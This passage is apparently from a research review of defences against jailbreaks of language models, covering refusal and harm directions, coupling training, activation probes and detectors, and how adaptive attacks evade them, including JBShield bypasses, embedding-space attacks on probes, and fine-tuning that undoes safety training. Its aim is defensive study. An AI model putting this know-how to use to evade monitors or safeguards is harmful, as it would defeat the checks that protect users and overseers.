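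The separate harm signal was less useful for catching disguised requests. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 1,712 reworded harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, letting it flag as many harmless prompts as each model refused. Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts at the instruction token, while the models themselves refused 32%. It caught 44% at the template token, but the signal there mostly tracks the model's decision whether to refuse. Part of that gain came from refusals missed by the phrase search used to count them. The researchers examined 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers and found that only 13 gave harmful help.

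These results conflict with the more promising results from Zhao and colleagues. Their detector, Latent Guard, had 75% accuracy on one kind of attack against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, had 17.8%. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, which used 15 models and different prompts, Llama Guard 3 beat the original Latent Guard every time. Part of the weakness is in Latent Guard itself, since a linear probe trained on 4,000 examples and reading the same token caught 31%, about as many as the models refused.

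A harm signal can therefore be independent of refusal and still be easy to lower by rewording a request. If tying refusal to a harm signal made a model ignore its other cues for refusing, this would be especially risky with a signal that is easy to lower, because the model could then miss more reworded requests than before.

### Readable harm without refusal across languages

Languages with little training data offer a natural case in which a model can represent a request as harmful internally yet not refuse it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages such as English and Japanese each made up more than 1% of it, and low-resource ones such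 as Swahili and Yoruba each made up less than 0.1%. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each language.

On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Qwen's refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6% to 28.8%, and Gemma's fell the least, from 94.5% to 70.3%. The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to respond to those languages.

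The researchers then computed a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and most languages were above 0.85, including some in which the models rarely refused. Removing the same direction in the high-resource languages cut refusals to nearly zero in Qwen and to less than 15% in the other two models, so the direction also affects whether these models refuse.

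An AUC does not depend on the overall level of the scores, and harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. Suppose harmful English prompts score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful Yoruba prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about 1, the direction still separates the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses none of the harmful prompts.

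Adding the harm direction restored many of the missing refusals, but the model still didn't refuse some prompts. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition, as their lower scores would suggest. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need to learn a better representation of harm where the separation is weak.

They also built a repair that uses a small classifier to label each prompt, then adds the harm direction to prompts labeled harmful and removes it from the others. The classifier takes as input ten numbers derived from the harm directions of high-resource languages, and the researchers set it up for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. With this repair, the refusal rate was 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, compared with about 34 points without any intervention. Two earlier steering methods with comparable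 training data produced gaps of 33.6 and 6.8 points.

The title separates action from representation more sharply than the evidence supports. A harm signal that ranks prompts correctly but stays too low to trigger refusal is partly a failure of both. The direction also comes from the final token of the prompt, so it may partly measure a weak tendency to refuse instead of a separate judgement of harm. Whatever the direction measures, the result gives a natural example of inputs that get past refusal without erasing the harm signal.

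### Reading a signal and writing it

Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to decide where to add the harm direction. A small experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) suggests why that helps. The attack it tested acts on the model's reply and leaves the prompt unchanged, so the activations at the end of the prompt are exactly the same with and without the attack. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

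A probe that read the end of the prompt caught all the harmful prompts in the attack test and flagged none of the ordinary harmless ones. This was an easy test, because the attack couldn't affect what the probe read and the harmful prompts resembled the ones it was trained on. The probe flagged 12% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On harmful prompts from a different source, its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49.

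Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the activations. At the best setting, the model refused 83% of harmful requests but also 40% of harmless ones. Weaker and stronger settings did worse, either making the model refuse too broadly or disrupting its text. The direction was accurate for detecting harm, but adding it was a crude way to restore refusal because it makes the model represent harmless prompts as harmful.

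The results depended heavily on which tokens Kwon added the direction to. In a comparison at one fixed strength, adding it at every token restored 58% of refusals on harmful requests, with a 40% false refusal rate. Adding it only during the reply restored 48%, with a 12% false refusal rate, because this didn't change how the model processed the prompt.

Even if a signal detects harmful requests accurately, strengthening it may therefore not make the model refuse the right requests. An added probe avoids this problem because it can block a request without changing the model's activations. Tying refusal to the signal can also avoid it, because training can change how the model responds to the signal without strengthening the signal on every prompt.

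### Part of a model can predict its refusals

Predicting whether a model will refuse may not require the complete model. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) built surrogate classifiers that make this prediction using only part of the model. They measured agreement with the whole model by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted refusals that are real) with recall (the share of real refusals that the surrogate predicts). The best surrogates scored above 80% with as little as 20% of the model.

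Attacks developed against a surrogate often work on the full model too, so an attacker who has part of a model can prepare attacks with fewer resources.

The finding raises the concern that even when refusal draws on several internal signals, a much smaller classifier may reproduce the resulting decision well enough to serve as a target. It doesn't establish that refusal depends on one direction, because a fifth of a model contains many directions and a surrogate may combine several of them.

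### What small open models leave open

Most of this evidence comes from models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues also included models with 70 billion and 72 billion, so size alone didn't prevent single-direction control in the open models of 2024. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more, and suggest that larger models may have more redundant circuits that separate the directions they studied. Neither result shows how a current closed model behaves, because its developers may have trained it differently and given it more weights.

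Extrapolating from small models is also risky because their results differ. Removing one direction ended refusal in OLMo and Qwen, roughly halved it in Llama and barely affected it in GPT-OSS-20B, although a different intervention did work on GPT-OSS-20B. We can't use results that vary this much between models of similar size, and between two methods applied to the same model, to estimate the effect on a closed model. They show only that ordinary safety training sometimes leaves refusal dependent on a direction that a white-box attacker can remove.

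A removal experiment may overstate the danger from users of a closed model, because they can send only text. It can also miss text attacks that succeed without affecting the direction the researchers chose.

These interventions also test a model without the safeguards around it, so removing a refusal direction doesn't show whether a separate guard model would block the request or the answer. Developers of closed models can run the same experiments on their own weights with those safeguards in place, but outside researchers can't check the internal results unless the company gives them access.

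## Models trained to refuse when they recognise harm

Ordinary safety training leaves only a loose link between recognising harm and refusing, and developers can weaken it by accident. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions or mathematics problems, to produce 138 altered models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests they answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

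The researchers fitted harm probes to the original models at the last instruction token and the last template token, then applied them unchanged to the altered models. At the instruction token, the gap between harmful and harmless scores, measured relative to their spread, stayed between 97% and 113% of its original size, even in a model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template token, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the gap, while the others kept 87%. Scores for the harmful requests that a model answered had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

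On requests from new sources, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the gap at the instruction token, so the harm signal faded a little. The experiment also doesn't show that the change at the template token caused the loss of refusals. But the harm signal clearly outlasted refusal, and coupling is meant to make refusal follow that signal.

### How HARC works

Chua and colleagues call their method HARC, for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. It trains a model to have high harm and refusal signals on harmful inputs and low ones on harmless inputs. The researchers measure both signals in the prompt and again in the reply, which gives four directions. In the prompt, they take harm from the last instruction token and refusal from the last template token. In the reply, they average the activations over the first 32 tokens and compute

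$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{reply}} = \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average for one kind of reply. They then rescale each direction to length one. To get harmful replies, they removed the refusal direction from a model that would otherwise have refused. The refusal formula subtracts harmful replies rather than harmless ones so that the subject of the request largely cancels out.

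The reply directions are meant for attacks that lower the harm signal in the prompt but not in the answer. But they cover only the opening of the reply, and a model can start to refuse and then give the harmful answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a coding model trained on harmful examples did this on nine of ten requests for which its initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6.

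Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model behaves in unwanted ways. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\; 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

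$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\; p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose a harmful prompt has a harm cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of −0.1, and the margin is 0.5. Each term is a hinge loss, which is zero when the cosine is above the margin and grows as the cosine falls below it. The harm term is therefore zero and the refusal term is 0.6, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. HARC applies the same losses to the reply.

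The loss simply adds the two terms, so it doesn't make refusal depend on the harm signal. It rewards a high refusal signal on harmful prompts, whatever produces it. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. They don't report removing the harm direction from a trained model to see whether it stops refusing, so we don't know how much its refusals depend on that direction.

Two further terms complete the loss. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. The other keeps its behaviour on harmless requests close to that of the original model, by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities for the next token. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is

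$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.09$$

This term is zero when the probabilities are identical. Chua and colleagues count it ten times as heavily as each of the others because they found general ability the easiest to damage. They keep the model's original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, equal to about 1% of the model.

HARC applies the coupling only in layers where harm and refusal have clearly different directions and each direction is similar in the prompt and the reply. Its score for a layer is

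$$(1 - |c_{\text{prompt}}|)\,(1 - |c_{\text{reply}}|)\,|c_{\text{harm}}|\,|c_{\text{ref}}|$$

Here $c_{\text{prompt}}$ and $c_{\text{reply}}$ are the cosines between harm and refusal in the prompt and in the reply, $c_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the two harm directions, and $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the two refusal directions. With values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the cosine between harm and refusal in the reply were 0.9, the score would drop to 0.05. Training starts with the two best layers and increases to four. On Llama-3.1-8B, it ended with layers 25 to 28 of 32.

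Training also shifts the activations, so directions computed at the start gradually stop matching harm and refusal in the current model. Every 200 steps, HARC computes new directions, mixes them with the old ones in a 3:7 ratio, and scores the layers again.

### Results against other defences

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with five other defences. Refusal training uses the same prompts as HARC but trains the model only to reproduce the reply paired with each one, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and an ordinary answer if it is harmless. Preference training uses 3,000 pairs of replies to make the safe reply in each pair more likely relative to the unsafe one. Conditional steering involves no training. If the prompt meets a set condition, it adds a refusal direction to the activations while the model runs.

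The other two defences disrupt harmful activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a method that trains a model to move its activations on harmful content away from their original values, so that a harmful answer breaks down as the model writes it. The paper contrasts this with using a probe to detect such activations and stop the reply. Schwinn (2024) later cast doubt on the method's robustness with white-box attacks in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. RepBend similarly pushes activations on unsafe prompts away from their original values while keeping those on safe prompts in place.

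The tests used four published black-box attacks, with 100 harmful requests each. A language model rated every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call the result an attack success rate, but it reflects how fully the replies complied as well as how many did. A value of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies complied fully and the rest refused, or that every reply gave only general information with a warning. The false refusals in the table come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that overcautious models tend to refuse.

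| Defence | Llama: all attacks | Llama: code disguise | Llama: false refusals | Qwen: all attacks | Qwen: code disguise | Qwen: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
| Refusal training | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 0.397 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 0.392 | 5.7% |
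| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.295 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 0.025 | 100% |
| Conditional steering | 0.355 | 0.343 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 0.402 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6% |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 | 0.060 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 0.190 | 5.7% |

HARC cut the average attack score from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen-2.5-7B. It also cut false refusals by more than two-thirds and hardly changed average performance on five tests of general ability. RepBend had lower attack scores on both models but refused most or all of the harmless prompts, so its low scores are weak evidence that it recognises harm.

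The comparison may somewhat overstate HARC's advantage, because Chua and colleagues had to write their own version of RepBend, and circuit breakers worked poorly on Qwen even after they changed the settings. HARC also increased false refusals more on larger models. On Qwen-2.5-72B, it lowered the attack score from 0.523 to 0.148, but false refusals rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on a second benchmark. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and false refusals rose by only a few percentage points on either benchmark.

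Part of HARC's benefit comes from its refusal examples, not just coupling. Chua and colleagues measured this on three of the four attacks by training models without some terms of the loss. On Llama, the refusal examples and the KL term lowered the average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and coupling then lowered it to 0.120. On Qwen, the same steps lowered it from 0.631 to 0.400 and then to 0.173. Coupling accounts for about 30% of the reduction on Llama and about half on Qwen.

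The case for coupling in both the prompt and the reply is weaker. On Llama, coupling in only one of them gave attack scores of 0.120 and 0.113, no worse than the full method, which couples in both. On Qwen, coupling in the prompt alone scored 0.147, better than the full method. The full method had the fewest false refusals on both models, though.

### Requests disguised as code

HARC helped least against harmful requests disguised as code. With HARC, scores on this attack fell from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. Llama's scores on the other three attacks started between 0.245 and 0.655 and fell to 0.060 or less. As mentioned earlier, the activations of prompts disguised as code are nearly orthogonal to the harm and refusal directions, like those of harmless prompts.

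A defence that only strengthens an existing signal can't separate inputs that have the same signal value. Suppose training makes the harm cosine four times as large. A reworded request with a cosine of 0.15 rises to 0.60 and exceeds the margin of 0.5, but a code-disguised request at 0.01 rises only to 0.04. Multiplying by 50 would bring the disguised request up to the margin, along with any harmless prompt that started at 0.01. The model needs other information to refuse one and answer the other.

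Chua and colleagues instead attribute the result to the loss having little effect on activations that are nearly orthogonal to the two directions. But the gradient of a cosine $p$ with respect to the activation $h$ has length $\sqrt{1-p^2}/\|h\|$, which for a given length of $h$ is greatest when $p$ is zero. So the loss would strongly affect code-disguised requests if they were in the training data. The training data contained none of the test prompts for this attack, so the model probably learned to strengthen features of plainly worded requests that the disguised ones lack. The researchers suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions. That could work if the model represents their harm along some other direction, but not if it fails to recognise the harm.

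Coupling weakened this attack somewhat. Refusal training alone had made both models more vulnerable to it, raising the scores to 0.455 and 0.505. With the refusal examples and the KL term but no coupling, the scores were 0.390 and 0.490, and adding coupling lowered them by 0.10 and 0.15. The harm signal in the reply may explain part of this reduction, because it was moderate even when the signal in the prompt was nearly absent. On Llama, coupling in the reply alone gave a score of 0.220, the lowest of any version. On Qwen, coupling in the prompt alone worked better than coupling in the reply alone, with scores of 0.270 and 0.330.

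Adding preference training after HARC lowered the code-disguise score on both models, to 0.060 on Llama and 0.190 on Qwen. Preference training compares whole replies, so it may teach a model to avoid harmful answers without relying on the harm directions that HARC uses. The average over all attacks fell to 0.015 on Llama but rose from 0.133 to 0.260 on Qwen, because Qwen's scores on the other three attacks rose from 0.140 or less to between 0.230 and 0.350. The extra training seems to have undone some of HARC's gains on Qwen.

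### Attackers who know the method

Chua and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks on the coupled directions. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could target those directions or the trained layers, and that adaptive tests are needed before anyone makes strong claims about deployed systems. HARC's low attack scores therefore don't show whether coupling creates a single target.

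If the earlier calculation for two probes roughly applies here, coupling makes an attack harder, though by less than two independent signals would. An attacker could defeat the original model by lowering the refusal signal alone. HARC's hinge loss tends to raise both the harm and refusal signals on harmful prompts, so the attacker has to lower each of them further. But HARC also raised the cosine between the two directions in the layers it trained, and when directions are similar, having to lower a second signal adds little to the change an attacker needs. This reasoning is simplified because it ignores that HARC reads the two signals at different tokens.

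An attacker who can retrain the model can undo HARC without finding such an input. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC version of Llama to the original model's behaviour. Refusal training was about as easy to undo, while circuit breakers kept some effect up to about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to HARC's narrow changes to the activations, which preserve the model's other abilities but leave less for an attacker to reverse.

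Training on harmful examples can also undo defences that directly disable the production of harmful text. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights responsible for harmful answers, such training largely restored the answers, although some looked like instructions but had no usable content.

### Training against probes

HARC raises the harm signal on harmful prompts so that the model refuses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead trains a model to lower the harm signal in its own replies. The researchers began with two models that readily answer harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction they had removed and a Mistral 7B that had no safety training of this kind. At each step, the model wrote replies, harm probes scored the activations at every token, and training adjusted the model to lower the scores. A KL term again limited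 other changes.

The outcome depended on whether the researchers updated the probes. When they kept the probes fixed, the model soon satisfied the training objective while still giving harmful answers. Suppose that harmful text scores 2 on a probe and harmless text scores −1, and that training pushes every score to −1 or below. The model can achieve this by shifting all its activations so that every score falls by 4, to −2 and −5. The probe then flags nothing, although harmful and harmless text are as far apart as before. The researchers saw a shift of this kind. When they instead updated the probes after every step to fit the changed activations, this shortcut stopped working and harmful answers became much rarer.

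They also compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear probes, any one of which could flag a token. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 on 40 requests not used in training. They tested direct requests, a white-box attack that automatically searches for an effective input, and an attack in which the attacker can control how the model's reply begins.

| Probes used in training | Mistral: direct | Mistral: white-box search | Mistral: controlled opening | Llama: direct | Llama: white-box search | Llama: controlled opening |
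|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| One, frozen | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Sixteen, frozen | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| One, updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Sixteen, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The model evaded sixteen frozen probes as well as it evaded one. Updating the probes mattered far more than adding them. This is only indirect evidence on the single-target question, because the evasion came from training that could change the model's weights, whereas an attacker usually has to find an input that works on a fixed model.

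The low scores under attack also warrant some caution. Before training, both models gave more harmful answers when asked directly than under the white-box search, so that search was a weak test. The researchers note that none of the attacks were adaptive to the probes, and they call the results a proof of concept. The controlled-opening attack is more informative because it scored 0.59 against the original Llama with its refusals intact and only 0.07 against the version trained with 16 updated probes.

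The trained models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests. More often they answered a harmless version of the request, gave an answer with no usable content or produced broken text. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish". Because the models relied so little on refusing, removing their refusal direction changed their harmfulness scores by at most 0.07, whereas it raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The method keeps models from depending on a refusal direction, but it doesn't specify what they should do instead of complying.

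The researchers fitted new linear probes after training to test a common objection, that this kind of training might hide harm from the probes developers need for monitoring. The new probes ranked a random harmful text above a random harmless one 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% before training. Probes could therefore still detect harm, but a developer would have to refit them. The new probes may have partly responded to particular words, since one gave its highest scores in a harmless recipe to the word "bomb".

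Further training removed this benefit even more easily than it removed HARC's. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama's rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. A customer could therefore disable the protection by accident when adapting the model to an ordinary task. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the further training overrides the small set of weights their method adds.

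### A gate that needs no retraining

A separate gate doesn't require changing the model. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) introduces one that computes a score from the model's activations for a prompt and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Its inputs are the activations' component along the refusal direction at every layer and the outputs of non-linear harm classifiers, which read several tokens and layers. A random forest, a collection of small decision trees that vote, combines these inputs into the score.

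On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, the gate cut the attack success rate on requests for malware from 91% to 4%, with no false refusals on four sets of common-sense questions. Those questions are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, so they are a lenient test. *AlignTree* (2025), an earlier version with a longer appendix, reports that the success rate was 89% when the gate used only the refusal direction and 33% when it used only the non-linear classifiers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate on these requests was 5% with either the full gate or the refusal direction alone. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's weaker safety training. A gate that uses only the refusal direction apparently catches few harmful requests when the model itself seldom refuses.

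The same version describes an adaptive white-box test in which no attack got past the gate. The test covered only 39 prompts per model, and four or five of them succeeded without the gate. The attack searched for inputs that would defeat the model, apparently without trying to lower the gate's score, so the test doesn't show whether the gate would stop an attacker who targeted both.

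## Attack tests of defences that read internal states

The hardest test of a detector that reads activations is an attacker who knows how it works. JBShield's developers reported in 2025 that some attacks never got past their detector, including ones they had adapted to it. Derya and Sunar then tailored an attack more closely to the detector, and on average 46.2% of their inputs got an unsafe answer without triggering it. They had white-box access to the model, Llama-3-8B, and to the detector's directions and thresholds, but they could change only the text of the prompt.

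The average leaves out attempts that never produced an input to test. With those included, about 43% of the 500 attempts across the five settings succeeded.

### Two signals that had to agree

JBShield computes two scores from the activation at the prompt's last token. One uses a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other uses a direction that separates known attacks from plainly worded harmful prompts. The detector flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. This rule is presumably meant to leave plainly worded harmful prompts to the model's own refusals, but it also lets an attacker evade detection by lowering only one score.

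In all five settings, the attack score stayed above its threshold for every input, while the harm score fell below its threshold for at least 98.9% of them. JBShield reads two signals but still gives attackers a single target, because it flags a prompt only when both scores are high. By the earlier margin calculation, if the two directions are orthogonal and each score has to fall by $m$, an attacker can beat this rule with a change of $m$. Beating a detector that flags a prompt when either score is high takes a change of at least $m\sqrt{2}$, but such a detector produces more false alarms.

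The attack worked only because the testers adapted it to the detector. When they targeted the model's refusals and ignored JBShield, at most 6.1% of their inputs succeeded. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt didn't help, and success rates ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. JBShield can also alter the model's activations when it detects either signal, to push the model toward a safe reply. With this feature on, 23.5% to 30.7% of the inputs still succeeded.

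### How the replacement scores a prompt

Derya and Sunar built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which checks whether the refusal signal is consistent across layers and token positions. For each prompt, it computes the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers (18, 25 and 32) and at each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint, $f(x)$.

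To calibrate RTV, the researchers computed fingerprints for 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts. Each group has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. RTV measures how far a new prompt lies from a group by the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if it is unusual for that group:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu)}$$

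The prompt's score is its distance to the nearer group:

$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\; d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose a fingerprint had only two numbers, one from a middle layer and one from the last layer. Harmless prompts average (−0.1, −0.1) and harmful ones (0.3, 0.3), and in both groups the two numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. A disguised request gives (−0.1, 0.3). Each number would be ordinary by itself, but the second is eight standard deviations from the harmless average and the first is eight from the harmful average, so the score is 8. A bluntly worded harmful request at (0.35, 0.25) is one standard deviation from the harmful average on each number, so it scores $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

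RTV would flag the disguised request and pass the blunt one, because it looks for prompts that resemble neither group. It relies on the model to refuse plainly harmful requests. If harmless fine-tuning weakens those refusals, as it did in many of the models that Cao and colleagues altered, RTV won't block the plainly harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

Ordinary prompts of both kinds had a median score of 2.7, while the inputs that had beaten JBShield's rule had a median of 7.1. With a threshold that about 5% of ordinary prompts exceeded, RTV caught all 164 of these inputs. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 81.1% of them.

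RTV did less well on inputs that read like ordinary text. Derya and Sunar tested it on nine published attacks, with 50 prompts from each. It caught every prompt from five of them but only 58% from an attack that produces fluent, natural wording. JBShield caught 77% of that attack's prompts, but it had an advantage over RTV, which needs no attack examples. JBShield needs 30 examples of each kind of attack and assumes that the defender knows which kind to expect.

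### Why the replacement held up better

Catching inputs fitted to a different detector is a weak test, so Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV itself, with full knowledge of its fingerprint, calibration data and threshold. They tried two versions of the attack on 100 prompts each, which succeeded on 4% and 7%. The better one took an average of 514.5 search steps per prompt, compared with 39.6 for the attack on JBShield, which accounts for the reported 13-fold increase in computation.

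The computing ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the testers stopped each search after 600 steps. The ratio could not have exceeded about 15, however strong the defence was. Successful searches took 181 steps on average, less than five times the JBShield figure, and most of the extra computing went into failed attempts.

Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. They say that suppressing refusal pushes the activation at layer 18 one way along the refusal direction, while imitating a harmless fingerprint requires pushing it the opposite way. The model answered in about 95% of the attempts, so the obstacle was the detector rather than refusal. They suggest that the 7% were requests that already resembled harmless ones.

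They don't credit the number of dimensions. Their comparison fits this view, because a 25-number fingerprint from five layers worked no better than the 15-number one. But that comparison used the inputs fitted to JBShield, and a fingerprint from layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of those, which left little room for improvement. The comparison also didn't test whether more layers would slow an attacker who had adapted to them.

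The conflict explanation is also open to doubt. Ordinary harmless prompts have harmless fingerprints and get answers, so passing the detector and avoiding refusal are compatible in principle. At layer 18, the inputs that beat JBShield lay between the harmful and harmless groups, which suggests that getting past refusal had moved them toward the harmless group. Every input that passed RTV also got an answer, but if the two aims conflicted, some should have passed RTV and then been refused.

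A simpler explanation is that an attacker can get an answer by moving a harmful request partway toward the harmless group, but must move it nearly all the way at three layers to pass RTV. This would still favour the defender, but RTV's strength would then depend on how far apart the two groups lie in a given model, and Derya and Sunar tested only one model.

Two further details of the test suggest that 7% is a low estimate. The paper's formula for the adaptive attack seems to reward the opposite of what the text describes, and if the code has the same error, the testers were partly working against their own attack. The threshold also favoured the defender by allowing a 5% false-positive rate, which is a hundred times the share of live traffic that the system of Cunningham and colleagues would have refused. A stricter limit on false positives would let more attacks through.

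### Probes under ordinary and adaptive attack

Harm probes show a similar gap between static and adaptive tests. Bailey and colleagues found that adaptive testers could often reduce a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while about 90% of their attacks still worked. Against published attacks that weren't fitted to the probes, linear and non-linear probes usually had at least 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers had trained these probes only on plain harmful and harmless text, with no examples of attacks. Probes that read activations during the reply did best, and simple difference-of-means probes did worse.

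A probe can therefore be useful against people who reuse known attacks even if it fails against a specialist. Its usefulness depends on how many attackers of each kind a service faces, which these tests can't measure.

Bailey and colleagues repeatedly attacked the probe, each time retraining it on all the attacks so far. The probe learned to catch every earlier attack, but after more than 70 rounds they could still find a new one that evaded it. They worked in embedding space, where they could choose from a continuous range of inputs. The result shows that many different activations can accompany harmful answers, but it does not show that text can produce all of them.

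Changing the model worked somewhat better than changing the probe. The researchers kept a probe fixed and trained the model to keep its harm signal readable under attack. Before this training, an embedding-space attack took about 10 minutes to reduce the probe's recall to zero, with a 95% success rate. Afterwards, it took about 10 hours and succeeded 35% of the time. The probe still missed all the harmful prompts in the end, so the training only slowed the attack and reduced the number of useful answers it produced.

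Hiding a signal can also make the model worse at its task, as in the database-code experiment mentioned earlier. Bailey and colleagues chose SQL, a language for querying databases, because running the code shows whether it is correct. They trained probes to detect when a small model, Gemma-2-2b, was writing SQL, then had testers try to hide the SQL writing from the probes. The model still wrote SQL, but its code was wrong more often when the probes covered more of its 26 layers. Accuracy fell somewhat more with probes built on sparse autoencoders.

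This is a reason for defenders to monitor many layers, even if an attacker can evade all of them. It also somewhat supports the reply that a model needs the signal to do the task, though a probe for SQL tracks the content of the task itself, which a harm probe may not.

Defences trained into the model face the same kind of attacker. Schwinn and Geisler report a 100% success rate for embedding-space attacks on circuit breakers, but they consider these attacks to require more access than an attacker would realistically have to a proprietary model.

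### Reading the reply as the model writes it

A harmful request can look harmless in the prompt and become recognisable once the model starts to answer. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked activations token by token in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. At the end of the prompt, the activations for disguised requests often overlapped with those for harmless ones, but they drifted toward the region of plainly harmful requests as the models answered. Vicuna's activations crossed the detector's threshold almost at once, while Llama 2's took more than 37 tokens.

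Their detector uses this drift. At each token, it computes the Mahalanobis distances to the harmless and harmful groups at eight layers and takes the difference at each layer. It averages these differences over the layers and the last eight tokens, giving more weight to recent values. If the average stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model classifies the exchange as safe or unsafe. In the tests, this was the monitored model itself. If the classification is safe, the detector resets its running score and the reply continues.

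Across 12 published attacks, the average defence rate was 95%, with a false-positive rate below 1.5%. The defence rate is the share of harmful requests that didn't get a harmful answer, so it includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. All 12 attacks are older than the detector, so the result applies only to static attacks. An attacker who adapted to the detector would have to keep the signal low throughout a harmful answer or fool the judge. Fooling the judge may not be very hard if it is the same model that the attack has already fooled.

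*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) also supports checking during the reply. Its method uses a safety-trained copy of the model to check the unfinished reply at a random fifth of the tokens, and stops the reply if any check indicates harm. This worked substantially better than a single check of the finished reply.

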